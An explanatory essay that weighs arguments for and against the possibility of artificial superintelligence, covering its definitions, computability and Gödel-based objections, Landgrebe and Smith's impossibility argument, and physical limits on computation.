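# Is artificial superintelligence possible? The theoretical arguments and the technical obstacles

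## What superintelligence means and what it takes to show that it is possible

Artificial superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that far outperforms people, including large groups of experts, at nearly every intellectual task. Researchers contrast it with human-level AI, which is about as capable as a typical person at most intellectual tasks and which many of them call artificial general intelligence (AGI). Nobody has built a superintelligence, and philosophers and computer scientists have argued since the 1960s about whether anybody could. Much of their disagreement comes from using one word for several different things.

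### How the definition became stricter

The most quoted early statement about superintelligence comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than any person can. Those machines could design still better ones, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". One can accept Good's definition without accepting this prediction, which requires the further assumption that each improvement does not make the next so much harder that the process stalls.

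The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made "superintelligence" the standard term. His definition, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) quote in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, covers any mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in almost every field people care about. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of one of the book's chapters, describes three forms such a mind could take. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together and does best on problems that split into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all, somewhat as people do things that other animals cannot.

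Each form of superintelligence needs its own argument. If a computer could match a human mind, faster hardware would be enough to produce a speed superintelligence. The argument for collective superintelligence needs evidence that more minds produce more results. A commenter on the summary disputed this because, by their count, significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. Another commenter replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. Neither had data that could distinguish between the two explanations. The main support for quality superintelligence is the analogy with animals, although Bostrom thought that any one of the three forms could eventually build the other two.

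In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) classify AI systems on a grid of performance and generality. Performance is measured against adults who have the relevant skill, and generality is the range of tasks over which a system reaches that performance. They grade what a system can do regardless of how it does it, so the system doesn't need to be conscious or think like a human.

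| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General system in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | about equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2, Competent | at least the median skilled adult | voice assistants | none |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile | grammar checkers | none |
| 4, Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
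| 5, Superhuman | better than everyone | Stockfish, AlphaZero | none; this cell is superintelligence |

The chess engine Stockfish has been in the top row for years, but it is nowhere near superintelligence because it only plays chess. Two columns are a crude way to record breadth, though. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that the grid makes generality all-or-nothing, and proposed five degrees of it, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied they are. The language models of 2026 are broad and uneven, so they fit such a scale better than either column.

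The top row also compares a machine with individuals, but most hard intellectual work is done by groups. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) therefore set a much higher standard in *From AGI to ASI*. A superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, roughly an entire research field or a large corporation, who spend ten years on a single problem, and it must finish in a tenth of the time or less. The experts may use only the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could build a superintelligence first and have it solve the problem. A machine that merely equalled human experts in every field would not meet this standard, although Genewein and colleagues concede that it would arguably be superintelligent in a weaker sense. They add that a machine could meet the standard without being omniscient or omnipotent.

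### Four claims in one word

Someone who says superintelligence is possible may mean that the idea is coherent, that physics permits such a machine, that a known kind of method could produce one, or that one will come soon. These claims require very different evidence.

A coherent definition of superintelligence must not contradict itself, and it must provide some way, at least in principle, to tell a superintelligence from a system that falls short. No experiment can settle whether a definition meets these conditions, but the existence of narrow superhuman systems helps by showing that "better than every person at this task" has a clear meaning.

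Whether superintelligence is physically possible depends on whether computers can do what brains do, and on how far the laws of nature allow them to surpass brains. Bostrom's figures, as reported in *Superintelligence 5*, suggest they could surpass brains by a wide margin: electronic components run about ten million times faster than neurons and can exchange signals about two million times faster, and a machine does not have to fit inside a skull. Genewein and colleagues add that engineers can copy a program together with everything it has learnt. These advantages do not show how to write a superintelligent program.

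The relevant evidence for a claim about methods is theorems about learning algorithms and measurements of what trained systems do as developers give them more computation and data. Researchers disagree sharply about such claims. *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*, an article in The Decoder, reports that LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, called forecasts of AGI within a year or two "completely delusional" and said that language models will never reach it. LeCun is disputing that method and that timetable. He is developing a different kind of AI, The Decoder also reports, and has argued that humans would stay in charge even if machines became far more capable than people.

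Estimating when superintelligence might arrive requires trends and forecasts. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into a single index, on which GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Since September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year among reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, and by 6 points a year among other models. The acceleration is some evidence that superintelligence will arrive soon. We can't use it to predict a date, because nobody knows which score would correspond to superintelligence, and the size of a point depends on the statistical model behind the index.

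Superintelligence can arrive soon only if it is coherent and physically possible, though it might use a method that nobody knows today. A proof that physics allows it would not show that it will arrive this decade, nor would a failed forecast show that physics rules it out. Kevin Kelly's essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) shows how easily these claims are confused. Kelly disputes five assumptions behind the belief that superhuman AI is coming soon, including that intelligence can grow without limit and that AI is already improving exponentially. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, points out that all five assumptions could be false and superintelligence could still exist, since it only has to outperform people.

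### The objection that intelligence has no single scale

One of Kelly's arguments does challenge whether the idea of superintelligence is coherent. If intelligence were a single quantity, Kelly writes, zoologists could rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, and they cannot. A squirrel remembers the locations of several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because there are many kinds of cognition, each with its own continuum.

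The AI researcher François Chollet reached a similar conclusion in an essay of the same year. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes a summary of it, which says that intelligence is situational and that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". On this view, a brain is one part of a system that includes a body, other people and a culture. The passage reproduced in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) shows that Chollet was arguing against the version of Good's explosion in which a "seed AI" slightly better than people starts to redesign itself. Even if his argument defeats that scenario, it leaves open whether people could build a superintelligence by slower means.

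Chilson and Schwitzgebel have since made the point more precisely. Suppose somebody weights a system's results on every type of task and adds them into one number. That number depends on the weights, and for any set of weights that produces one ranking of systems, an equally plausible set produces another. They expect AI to be "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things and poor at others, with occasional errors that few people would make.

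Even if all this is right, the definition of superintelligence still holds. CITP's reply gives the example of playing centre field in baseball, which takes running, throwing, hitting accurately and hitting with power. There is no natural formula for combining these skills, but every major-league centre fielder is far better at the position than the reply's author because they are better at each of these skills. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) gives a similar formal definition, in which a machine is superhuman if it outperforms people in at least one game, people never outperform it in any, and experts never judge its play below average.

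This avoids the problem of weights. Let pᵢ(M) be a machine's performance on task i and pᵢ(H) a person's. The machine dominates the person if pᵢ(M) ≥ pᵢ(H) on every task, with strict inequality on at least one. If M dominates H, then Σ wᵢpᵢ(M) is larger than Σ wᵢpᵢ(H) for any positive weights wᵢ, so Model X and Model Y must give the same ranking. The choice of weights can change the ranking only when the machine and the person are each better at some tasks, as with a chess engine and a taxi driver.

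Superintelligence requires superiority at *nearly* every task, so a little of the difficulty remains. If a machine lost to people at a handful of tasks, a determined critic could give those tasks most of the weight. The argument would then be about whether they matter, which is a reasonable question.

A commenter on the Princeton reply raised a better objection, that we know the component skills of a centre fielder but have no such list for intelligence. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) offers a provisional list of ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, and proposes to plot a system's results on each against those of a representative sample of adults. It also reports that existing tests leave large gaps, in learning and attention among other faculties. Percentiles also cannot distinguish a system that is slightly better than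 everyone in the sample from one that is enormously better. It may therefore be hard to establish that a particular machine is superintelligent, but this difficulty of measurement does not make the idea incoherent.

Kelly also argues from engineering that you cannot optimise every dimension at once, so a machine that does everything will lose to specialists. This is plausible for a single mechanism, but a general system can call on specialists, and one that hands its chess positions to Stockfish plays chess as well as Stockfish does. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing whole systems, including their built-in tools, though they admit this is like concluding that a calculator makes its owner more intelligent. Testing the whole system is still right when the question is what machines can do.

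The task list must include learning. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes Chollet's definition of AGI as a system that efficiently acquires skills and solves problems it was not designed or trained for. Good raised the same issue in chess, where a program might beat a grandmaster with a stored opening trap. He called this "a hollow victory" and proposed shuffling the pieces on the back row before each game. A superintelligence must also outperform people at unfamiliar tasks, but it need not succeed at every conceivable task. When LeCun denied in December 2025 that general intelligence exists, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence.

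### How current models are built

The known method most people have in mind is the one behind large language models. These models take in and produce tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each model is built around a neural network, a very long calculation whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The network takes a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for every token that could come next.

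Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text. At each position the training program looks up the probability p that the model gave to the token that really followed, and charges a penalty of −log₂ p. A probability of one half costs 1 bit, a quarter costs 2 bits, and certainty costs nothing. The program then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the penalty, and repeats this across trillions of tokens. The average penalty on text the model has not seen is its loss:

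L = −(1/N) Σ log₂ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here N is the number of tokens and xₜ is the token at position t. A lower loss means better prediction. Researchers have to test how a given fall in loss affects ability at mathematics or planning.

The unit of computation here is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A common rule of thumb is that pretraining takes about six FLOP per parameter per token. Pretraining a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

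A pretrained model continues text, and developers use reinforcement learning to make it much better at carrying out tasks. The model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training algorithm strengthens whatever behaviour led to high scores. This is easiest when a computer can check the result, as with a formal proof or software that comes with tests. Reinforcement learning also makes the model less dependent on human examples, because an attempt can score well using a method that no person ever wrote down.

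A trained model can use more or less computation for each answer. Models use this inference compute mostly to write out long reasoning, in which they try an approach, check it and start again, or to make many attempts in parallel. Developers also connect models to tools, such as a web browser or a system for running code, and let them work through many steps as agents.

By December 2026 the strongest systems built this way do work that would be remarkable from a team of specialists. Besides new mathematical proofs, Genewein and colleagues list the translation of Bun, a 500,000-line program, into another programming language in under two weeks, and the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, with draft patches. They judge current models superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to meet even their definition of human-level AI, which requires median human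 performance on most cognitive tasks. Researchers disagree sharply about what these results mean. The Decoder reports that Hassabis places humanity "in the foothills of the singularity". LeCun denies that language models are intelligent, because he thinks intelligence shows itself in solving new problems without prior training. No existing system performs as well across nearly all intellectual work as these systems do in software and mathematics, and none comes close to replacing a whole research field on whatever problem it is given.

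## The argument that intelligence can be computed

The best-known argument that a machine could have human-level intelligence starts from the human brain, the only thing known to have it. The argument has three premises.

1. The brain is a physical system of finite size.
2. A computer with enough time and memory can simulate any finite physical system as precisely as anyone needs.
3. A simulation precise enough to respond as a brain would respond can do the brain's intellectual work.

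It follows that a computer can do the intellectual work that a brain does. This conclusion covers only human-level AI, and it would be true even if the computer had to be the size of a planet and took a century to produce each sentence.

The third premise needs less defence than the other two, because most intellectual work is like a proof, which is still a proof when it is simulated. The premise looks suspicious at first because simulating a physical event, such as a storm, doesn't reproduce its physical effects.

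### Procedures and physical systems

The Church-Turing thesis does not support the second premise, though people often cite it for that purpose. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently tried to define what it means to compute something. Turing imagined a machine that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, one at a time, following a finite table of rules. According to the thesis, such a machine can compute every function that a person could compute by following a fixed procedure with pencil and paper. The thesis applies only to procedures, and a brain may not be following one, just as a waterfall is not. It therefore leaves open whether a Turing machine could reproduce what either of them does.

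*Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (Deutsch, 1985) proposes a principle of physics that bears on brains, which is that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every physical system that can be realised with finite resources. The computer must work "by finite means", so each step involves only a finite part of it and follows a rule that can be written down in full. "Perfectly" means that no experiment on the inputs and outputs could tell the simulation from the original, even statistically.

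If classical physics is true, Turing's machine does not meet this standard of perfect simulation. Classical quantities vary continuously, so a classical system has more possible states than the machine has finite inputs, and the machine can only approximate it. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer and argued that it could perfectly simulate every real finite system governed by the known forces. It computes exactly the same functions of whole numbers as a Turing machine. An ordinary computer can reproduce its results by multiplying matrices, though often extremely slowly.

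The argument about brains requires a weaker claim than Deutsch's principle, because an approximate simulation of a brain is enough. Heat constantly jostles the molecules in a brain, so no ability a person can rely on depends on the molecules' exact positions. The Church-Turing thesis would suit a different argument, which starts from the claim that thinking is a procedure.

Even the approximate version of the principle is a claim about nature that could be false. Deutsch gives the example of a device that reports, within a fixed time, whether any given computer program will ever finish. Turing proved that no Turing machine can do this for all programs, but neither logic nor the general postulates of quantum theory forbid such a device. We could test a theory that predicted one by running the programs the device classed as endless and seeing whether any finished. The reason to believe the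 second premise is that known physical laws seem not to allow such devices, and nobody has found evidence of one in the brain.

### Emulation and evolution

*The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) gives two arguments for human-level AI that do not require anyone to understand how thinking works. The emulation argument is close to the one above. It holds that the brain is a machine, meaning a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws. It then claims that people will be able to emulate this machine by simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce roughly the same patterns of behaviour, and that if they do, there will be human-level AI. An engineer could in principle emulate a brain without understanding how it thinks, just as one can copy a circuit diagram without knowing what the circuit is for. Chalmers allows centuries for the work and assumes that no disaster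 or deliberate decision stops it.

Chalmers thinks the most important remaining objection is that the brain is not wholly mechanical. If something non-physical altered what neurons do, a simulation of the neurons would leave it out. He is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness but sees little evidence for this strong form. He doesn't consider the question entirely settled, however. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block object that an emulation might behave like a person without having a mind. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence by behaviour alone. Behaviour is also the right measure for superintelligence as Morris and colleagues define it.

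The claim that people *will be able* to emulate a brain is harder to defend. Chalmers supports it partly with physics and partly with biologists' growing ability to understand and simulate parts of the body. The physics shows at most that an emulation could exist, not that anyone could collect the information needed to build one. The most developed impossibility argument is about whether that information could be collected.

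According to the evolutionary argument, evolution produced human-level intelligence mechanically and without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too, much faster and without copying anything. Chalmers admits that one can resist this by supposing that evolution needed enormous luck, or a history too complicated to repeat. The worry about luck is serious because anyone who asks the question lives on a planet where evolution succeeded, however rarely that happens. Its success here is therefore poor evidence about the odds. If biologists are right about where we came from, the argument does show that intelligence can arise without a designer who has a theory of it.

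Neither argument shows that superintelligence is possible. Chalmers points out that making a brain emulation more accurate would not make it more intelligent, so going beyond human level would require a method that can be improved, such as machine learning.

### The objection from Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that a theorem of mathematical logic shows that minds are not computers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* describes the argument and the long dispute that followed. Kurt Gödel proved the theorem in 1931. It concerns formal systems, which are sets of axioms with mechanical rules of proof. For any consistent formal system S that contains enough arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G that amounts to "S does not prove G". If S proved G, S would be inconsistent. So if S is consistent,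 it does not prove G, which means G is true.

Lucas reasoned that a machine producing truths of arithmetic by fixed rules corresponds to some formal system S. The machine can never produce G, the Gödel sentence of S, but a person can see that G is true, so the person is not that machine. Adding G to the machine's axioms only creates a different machine with a new Gödel sentence. The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in 1989 and concluded that consciousness must arise from quantum processes, which might take a revolution in physics to explain.

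The weak step is the claim that a person "can see" that G is true. A person can prove only that *if* S is consistent, then G is true, and a machine that runs S can prove this as well. To conclude that G is true, the person has to know that S is consistent. Gödel's second theorem shows that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. If a person's mathematical reasoning corresponds to some system S, then the person can't prove the consistency of S either. Hilary Putnam put this objection to Lucas before the 1961 paper appeared.

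Lucas replied that people do contradict themselves, but "our inconsistencies are mistakes rather than set policies", and we correct them when we notice. He also pointed out that mathematicians can prove a system consistent from outside, as Gerhard Gentzen did for elementary number theory. But an outside proof uses its own assumptions, whose consistency can also be questioned, and it is unclear how people could reason about their own consistency without relying on their own beliefs. As a last resort, he argued that we may have to assume our own consistency in order to think at all, but that assumption could be false even if we need it.

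Paul Benacerraf added in 1967 that a person might be a machine so complicated that no person could write down its Gödel sentence. Lucas replied that other mathematicians and computers could help. They might, but that does not prove that anyone could write the sentence down.

Even if the argument worked, it would do little to show that superintelligence is impossible. Lucas himself said that it shows the mind to be better than a given machine in one respect, not in every respect. A superintelligence could outperform people at nearly every task and still be unable to prove one peculiar sentence about itself. Chalmers replies that if Penrose is right that brains use non-computable quantum processes, engineers might build artificial systems that use them too.

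### Landgrebe and Smith's impossibility argument

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith accept that the brain is physical but argue that machine intelligence is impossible because nobody can obtain the necessary mathematical models. Saba (2022), reviewing their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, called this perhaps the strongest argument ever made against human-level AI. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, October 2026) restates their case and answers the argument from physics.

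1. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, namely a living person in a natural and social environment.
2. Mathematics can model complex systems only partially, approximately and for limited purposes.
3. Computers execute algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
4. So no computer can reproduce human intelligence, however fast it is.

A complex system, in the technical sense used here, evolves, stays away from equilibrium, and behaves differently in different contexts. Its parts interact in ways that depend on what the parts are. It also has no stable phase space, meaning no fixed set of states it could be in. Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with "logic systems", where explicit equations can capture the system's behaviour.

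The formal core of the argument is ergodicity. Take a set of possible states with a probability μ defined on it, and a rule T that carries each state to the next and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Write T⁻¹(A) for the states that T carries into a set A. The system is ergodic if every set with T⁻¹(A) = A has probability 0 or 1. In other words, the states do not divide into separate regions that the system never leaves. George Birkhoff proved in 1931 that for an ergodic system and almost any starting state x,

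lim (n→∞) (1/n) Σₖ₌₀ⁿ⁻¹ f(Tᵏx) = E[f]

Here f is any quantity with a finite average. The left side is its average over one long history, and the right side is its average over all possible states. In a non-ergodic process the two can differ, so what we learn from one history depends on where it began.

Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from the economist and physicist Ole Peters. A gambler repeatedly plays a game that multiplies their wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average factor is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, a gain of 5 per cent per round. But the wealth of a gambler who wins as often as they lose shrinks by about 5 per cent per round, because √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949. If gamblers start with $100, the typical gambler has about 50 cents after 100 rounds, while a tiny number of enormous winners raise the average to about $13,000.

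The connection with AI is through training. A learning algorithm picks a function f with a low average error on its n examples,

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where ℓ measures the error on one example. Standard theory promises a similarly low error on new cases if they come from the same probability distribution as the examples. Landgrebe and Smith say that this condition always fails for human intelligence. People and their surroundings are non-ergodic, so the situations a machine will meet never come from the distribution it was trained on, and good results in training and testing guarantee nothing. They make a related point about the universal approximation theorems, which show that a large enough network can represent a given continuous function but not that training will find it.

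They answer the argument from physics in three ways. First, they say Deutsch's principle is a conjecture. Second, it helps only someone who already has the brain's equations and starting state, which would require knowing the quantum state of some 10²⁶ interacting particles and their surroundings. Third, even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one history of a non-ergodic system, so it could not serve as a model for predicting an open environment. They do not claim that a complex system's dynamics would be uncomputable if they were known.

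### Does a machine need such a model?

The gamble is non-ergodic, yet two lines of arithmetic model it completely, so non-ergodicity alone does not make a system impossible to model. Landgrebe and Smith agree that the example does not generalise to real complex systems, but then something else must make those systems impossible to model.

Non-ergodicity also does not imply that the future will come from a different distribution. Suppose a bag holds two coins, one that lands heads 90 per cent of the time and one that does so 10 per cent of the time, and somebody draws one and tosses it forever. The process is non-ergodic because the share of heads in any one sequence settles at 90 or 10 per cent, never at the 50 per cent average over both coins. Yet the probabilities for the drawn coin never change, and twenty tosses are usually enough to tell which coin it is. Human life does change in ways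 that the coin does not, but that is a separate fact from non-ergodicity, and it shows only that a learner lacks the usual guarantee. The learner may still do well without it.

Landgrebe and Smith claim in their book that mathematics *cannot* model complex systems. That claim needs a proof, and in his reply, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2024) finds none in the book. He distinguishes the claim that no method known today can model such systems from the claim that no method ever could. Turing proved an impossibility of the second kind when he showed that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. In Rapaport's view, Landgrebe and Smith assert the second claim but offer evidence only for the first.

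The figure of 10²⁶ particles matters only if building an intelligence requires copying a particular brain. In another reply to the book, *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, Simon (2024) compares brains with hurricanes. A computer can simulate a realistic hurricane, even though no meteorologist can predict which houses a given hurricane will hit next week. Similarly, a program might fail to predict what Simon will choose tomorrow and still have human-level intelligence.

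Evolution produced intelligence without first having a model of it. The developers of language models likewise did not write equations for conversation. They ran a training algorithm and got a network that converses. Landgrebe and Smith count the trained network as an "implicit" model and deny that such a model can capture a complex system as a whole. Counting it as a model keeps their third premise true, since every program then implements a model of some sort. But no mathematician has to devise this kind of model, so the limits of human mathematicians no longer settle the question, and the argument has to rest on the claim about training data.

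That claim would apply to people too. A person has only a few decades of experience, all of it from the past, and a brain shaped by ancestors who lived in other environments. Simon develops the point by distinguishing two meanings of "coping" with complex systems. If coping means controlling them as well as an accurate model would allow, people don't cope. For example, they can't tell whether it will rain next month, so they pack both sun cream and an umbrella. If coping means getting by with rules of thumb, nobody has shown that a computer can't do that.

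Landgrebe and Smith reply that intelligence is the brain's ability to respond adequately to new situations without any preparation. This seems incomplete for a materialist, because human success in unfamiliar situations is a mystery if nothing learnt from the past can prepare a system for them. If something can, Landgrebe and Smith need to explain what it is in the brain and why no artefact could have it. They come closest to explaining this with practical intelligence, which works below consciousness and for which, they say, no training data could exist. This is a real difficulty for a system that learns only from text, but it is less clear why it should stop a machine that learns by acting.

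Rapaport also argues that an intelligent machine doesn't need a complete model. Every model, including those in people's heads, leaves out most of the world, and a self-driving car is worth having if it has fewer serious accidents than human drivers. Landgrebe and Smith deny that they demanded perfection. They grant that language models are useful partial models, for instance of mostly correct syntax, but maintain that the total behaviour of a brain cannot be modelled. The dispute is then about how far partial models can go, and no theorem they cite establishes the limit.

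They predict that machines will fail tests that use fresh material, because machines cannot cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material". Taken literally, this is already false. Genewein and colleagues list a 2026 proof by AI that solutions to the equations of fluid flow can become infinite in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid, and another of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture about quantum speed-ups, written so that a computer can check it. Nobody had written these proofs before, so no model can have memorised them.

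Landgrebe and Smith's doubts about benchmarks don't apply to such results. They cite an OpenAI audit of 138 programming problems that a strong model had not solved consistently. The audit found material flaws in 59.4 per cent of the problems. They also cite evidence that models had seen some of the answers in training. They concede that bad tests do not prove machines incapable, and that models keep improving, though more modestly, on tests designed to prevent such leaks.

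They could still answer that the rules of mathematics stay fixed during a proof, whereas conditions in ordinary life can change. That is a fair reason not to infer from theorem proving that machines will manage a school or a negotiation. But this answer gives up the claim of mathematical impossibility and replaces it with a claim about how well machines learn in changing conditions, which experiments can test.

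## How far a machine could exceed the brain: physical limits, speed and copying

The argument from the brain supports only the possibility of machines about as capable as people. Brains are probably nowhere near the best that physics allows, though estimates of how much computing a brain does differ by a factor of ten thousand or more. If brains were close to that limit, machines would have little room to surpass them.

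### What the brain computes

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and estimated how many FLOP per second a computer would need to perform tasks as well as a brain does, given the right software. His main method adds up the computation needed to imitate the brain's parts. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons. One simple model of when a neuron fires takes 13 FLOP per simulated millisecond, or about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for all the neurons. The more detailed Hodgkin-Huxley model uses 120 FLOP per tenth of a millisecond, which raises the total to about 10¹⁷. If a single arithmetic step every ten milliseconds captures what matters about a neuron, the total drops to 10¹³. Simulating the signals that pass between neurons adds an amount in the same range.

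Carlsmith finds it plausible that matching the human brain's performance takes 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. He thinks 10¹⁵ is more likely than not to be enough, and gives less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. Some evidence suggests a higher figure. Neural networks that predict the output of retinal cells need a lot of computation, and scaling them up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. Carlsmith gives this estimate less weight because the retina differs from the rest of the brain in many ways and because nobody knows how much computation is needed to do what the retina does. Neuroscientists have not agreed on how detailed a model of a neuron has to be.

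An Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip that was state of the art in 2023, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers and draws 700 watts. This matches Carlsmith's middle figure but uses about 35 times the brain's power of roughly 20 watts. FLOP measure only arithmetic, however, and Carlsmith stresses that to match the brain a computer also needs enough memory, fast enough access to it, and software that may be very hard to create.

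### What physics allows

The physicist Rolf Landauer found a minimum energy cost for erasing information. The laws of motion never merge two different physical states into one, so the information in an erased bit has to go somewhere. It ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat. At temperature T the cost of each erased bit is at least k_B T ln 2, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, that is

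1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

At this limit, the brain's 20 watts (20 joules per second) would be enough for about 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures per second. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, estimates that one operation on 8-bit numbers requires about ten erasures, mainly because two numbers go in and only one comes out. At that rate, 20 watts would allow 7 × 10²⁰ operations per second, about 700,000 times Carlsmith's middle estimate for the brain. The factor is 7,000 with his high estimate and 70 million with his low one.

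Engineers could in principle go further, because Landauer's limit applies only to steps that destroy information. Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* gives the example of NOT, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. Anyone who knows the output can recover the input, so the operation destroys no information and need not produce heat. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can carry out any computation using only reversible steps.

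Quantum mechanics sets a separate limit on speed. A system with average energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ elementary operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Lloyd applies this to a one-kilogram computer, counting all the energy in its mass (E = mc² ≈ 9 × 10¹⁶ joules), and gets 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Hans Bremermann had earlier proposed a similar limit, mc²/h, or about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second for a kilogram. Critics said that he had misread the uncertainty principle, but his figure is within a factor of four of Lloyd's. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* accounts for gravity and tightens Lloyd's bound by a factor of a thousand for parallel computation and a billion for serial computation. In a real computer, nearly all the energy stays locked up in the mass of its particles and does no computing, so these figures are upper limits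 rather than forecasts.

Ordinary chips will stop becoming more efficient well before they reach Landauer's minimum. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates the least energy that the present kind of chip could use per operation. Storing a bit reliably takes perhaps ten to a hundred times Landauer's minimum. Each operation, even on 4-bit numbers, switches between 30 and 3,000 transistors, and every switch also charges a length of wire. The paper's middle estimate is that efficiency can improve about 200-fold over the H100, and its summary gives a range of 50 to 1,000. These estimates exclude reversible designs, which are very hard to build, and chips that compute with something other than electric charge.

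A 200-fold improvement would give about 6 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 20 watts. That is only six times Carlsmith's middle estimate, and well below his high one, so ordinary chips may never be much more energy-efficient than the brain. Their great advantage is that they can use far more than 20 watts. A gigawatt would power 50 million brains, and whether developers can get enough chips and electricity to use that much depends on industrial capacity rather than physical limits.

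Signals take longer to cross a larger machine. At the H100's clock rate, light travels only 16 centimetres between one tick and the next. But nerve signals are much slower. If electronic signals travel two million times faster than nerve signals, as Bostrom's figures imply, a nerve signal takes about 0.7 milliseconds to cross ten centimetres of brain. Light crosses a kilometre in about 0.003 milliseconds, so the far ends of a kilometre-wide machine could exchange messages some 200 times faster than the two sides of a brain can.

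### More computation is not the same as more intelligence

We can't infer from any of this what the extra operations would achieve. In a typical chess position a player has about 35 legal moves, so a program that examines every possibility does about 35 times as much work for each further move it looks ahead. With a thousand times more computation, it could look just under two moves further. Chess programs became superhuman because programmers, and later learning algorithms, found ways to ignore most of the possibilities. Genewein and colleagues argue more generally that brute-force search fails in almost every domain beyond toy problems, and that the breakthroughs came from searching more efficiently.

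Extra computation can bring similarly poor returns in learning. The philosopher Toby Ord said in an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours that halving the remaining error takes a million times as much computation. At that rate, the 200-fold gain in chip efficiency, spent entirely on training, would reduce the error by less than a quarter. This assumes that the method stays the same, and a small fall in error may bring a large gain in ability. Still, Ord's figure is a good reason not to assume that a machine with 700,000 times as many available operations would be 700,000 times as intelligent.

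### Copies of a human-level system

One argument for superintelligence avoids this difficulty because it does not depend on computation making any single mind cleverer. If developers had a program that could do the work of a human expert, they could use more computation to run more copies of it or to run each copy faster. Genewein and colleagues ask the reader to imagine millions or billions of such systems, each working orders of magnitude faster than a person. They find it hard to deny that this would be a step up to superintelligence, even if each system were only at human level.

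Developers would train one AI system and copy it, memories included, paying for the training only once, whereas a university takes decades to produce a hundred specialists in a subject. Developers could also pause copies when there is no work and restart them later with nothing forgotten. A copy running at a hundred times human speed would do the work of a forty-year career in about five months.

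The copies could also pool what they learn. If they have the same parameters, developers can average the changes that training makes to thousands of them and apply the result to all. People have to put their experience into words to share it, and most of it gets lost. Genewein and colleagues caution that a record of what another agent did is sometimes not enough to learn how to act, because it may not show which actions caused the result.

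The argument has a gap. Genewein and colleagues use "human-level" to mean the level of the *median* person, and a million people of median ability could not do the work of a physics department. For the argument to work, the program must at least be able to become an expert when trained as one. If it can, it needs no new quality of thought, because a research field consists entirely of human minds, and the strict definition of superintelligence only requires a system to outperform such a field.

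Running thirty thousand copies of a human-level AI at ten times human speed would require 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second, based on Carlsmith's middle estimate of the brain's computation. About 300,000 H100s could supply that, and the hardware is far within physical limits. The calculation makes the large assumption that the software would be as efficient as the brain.

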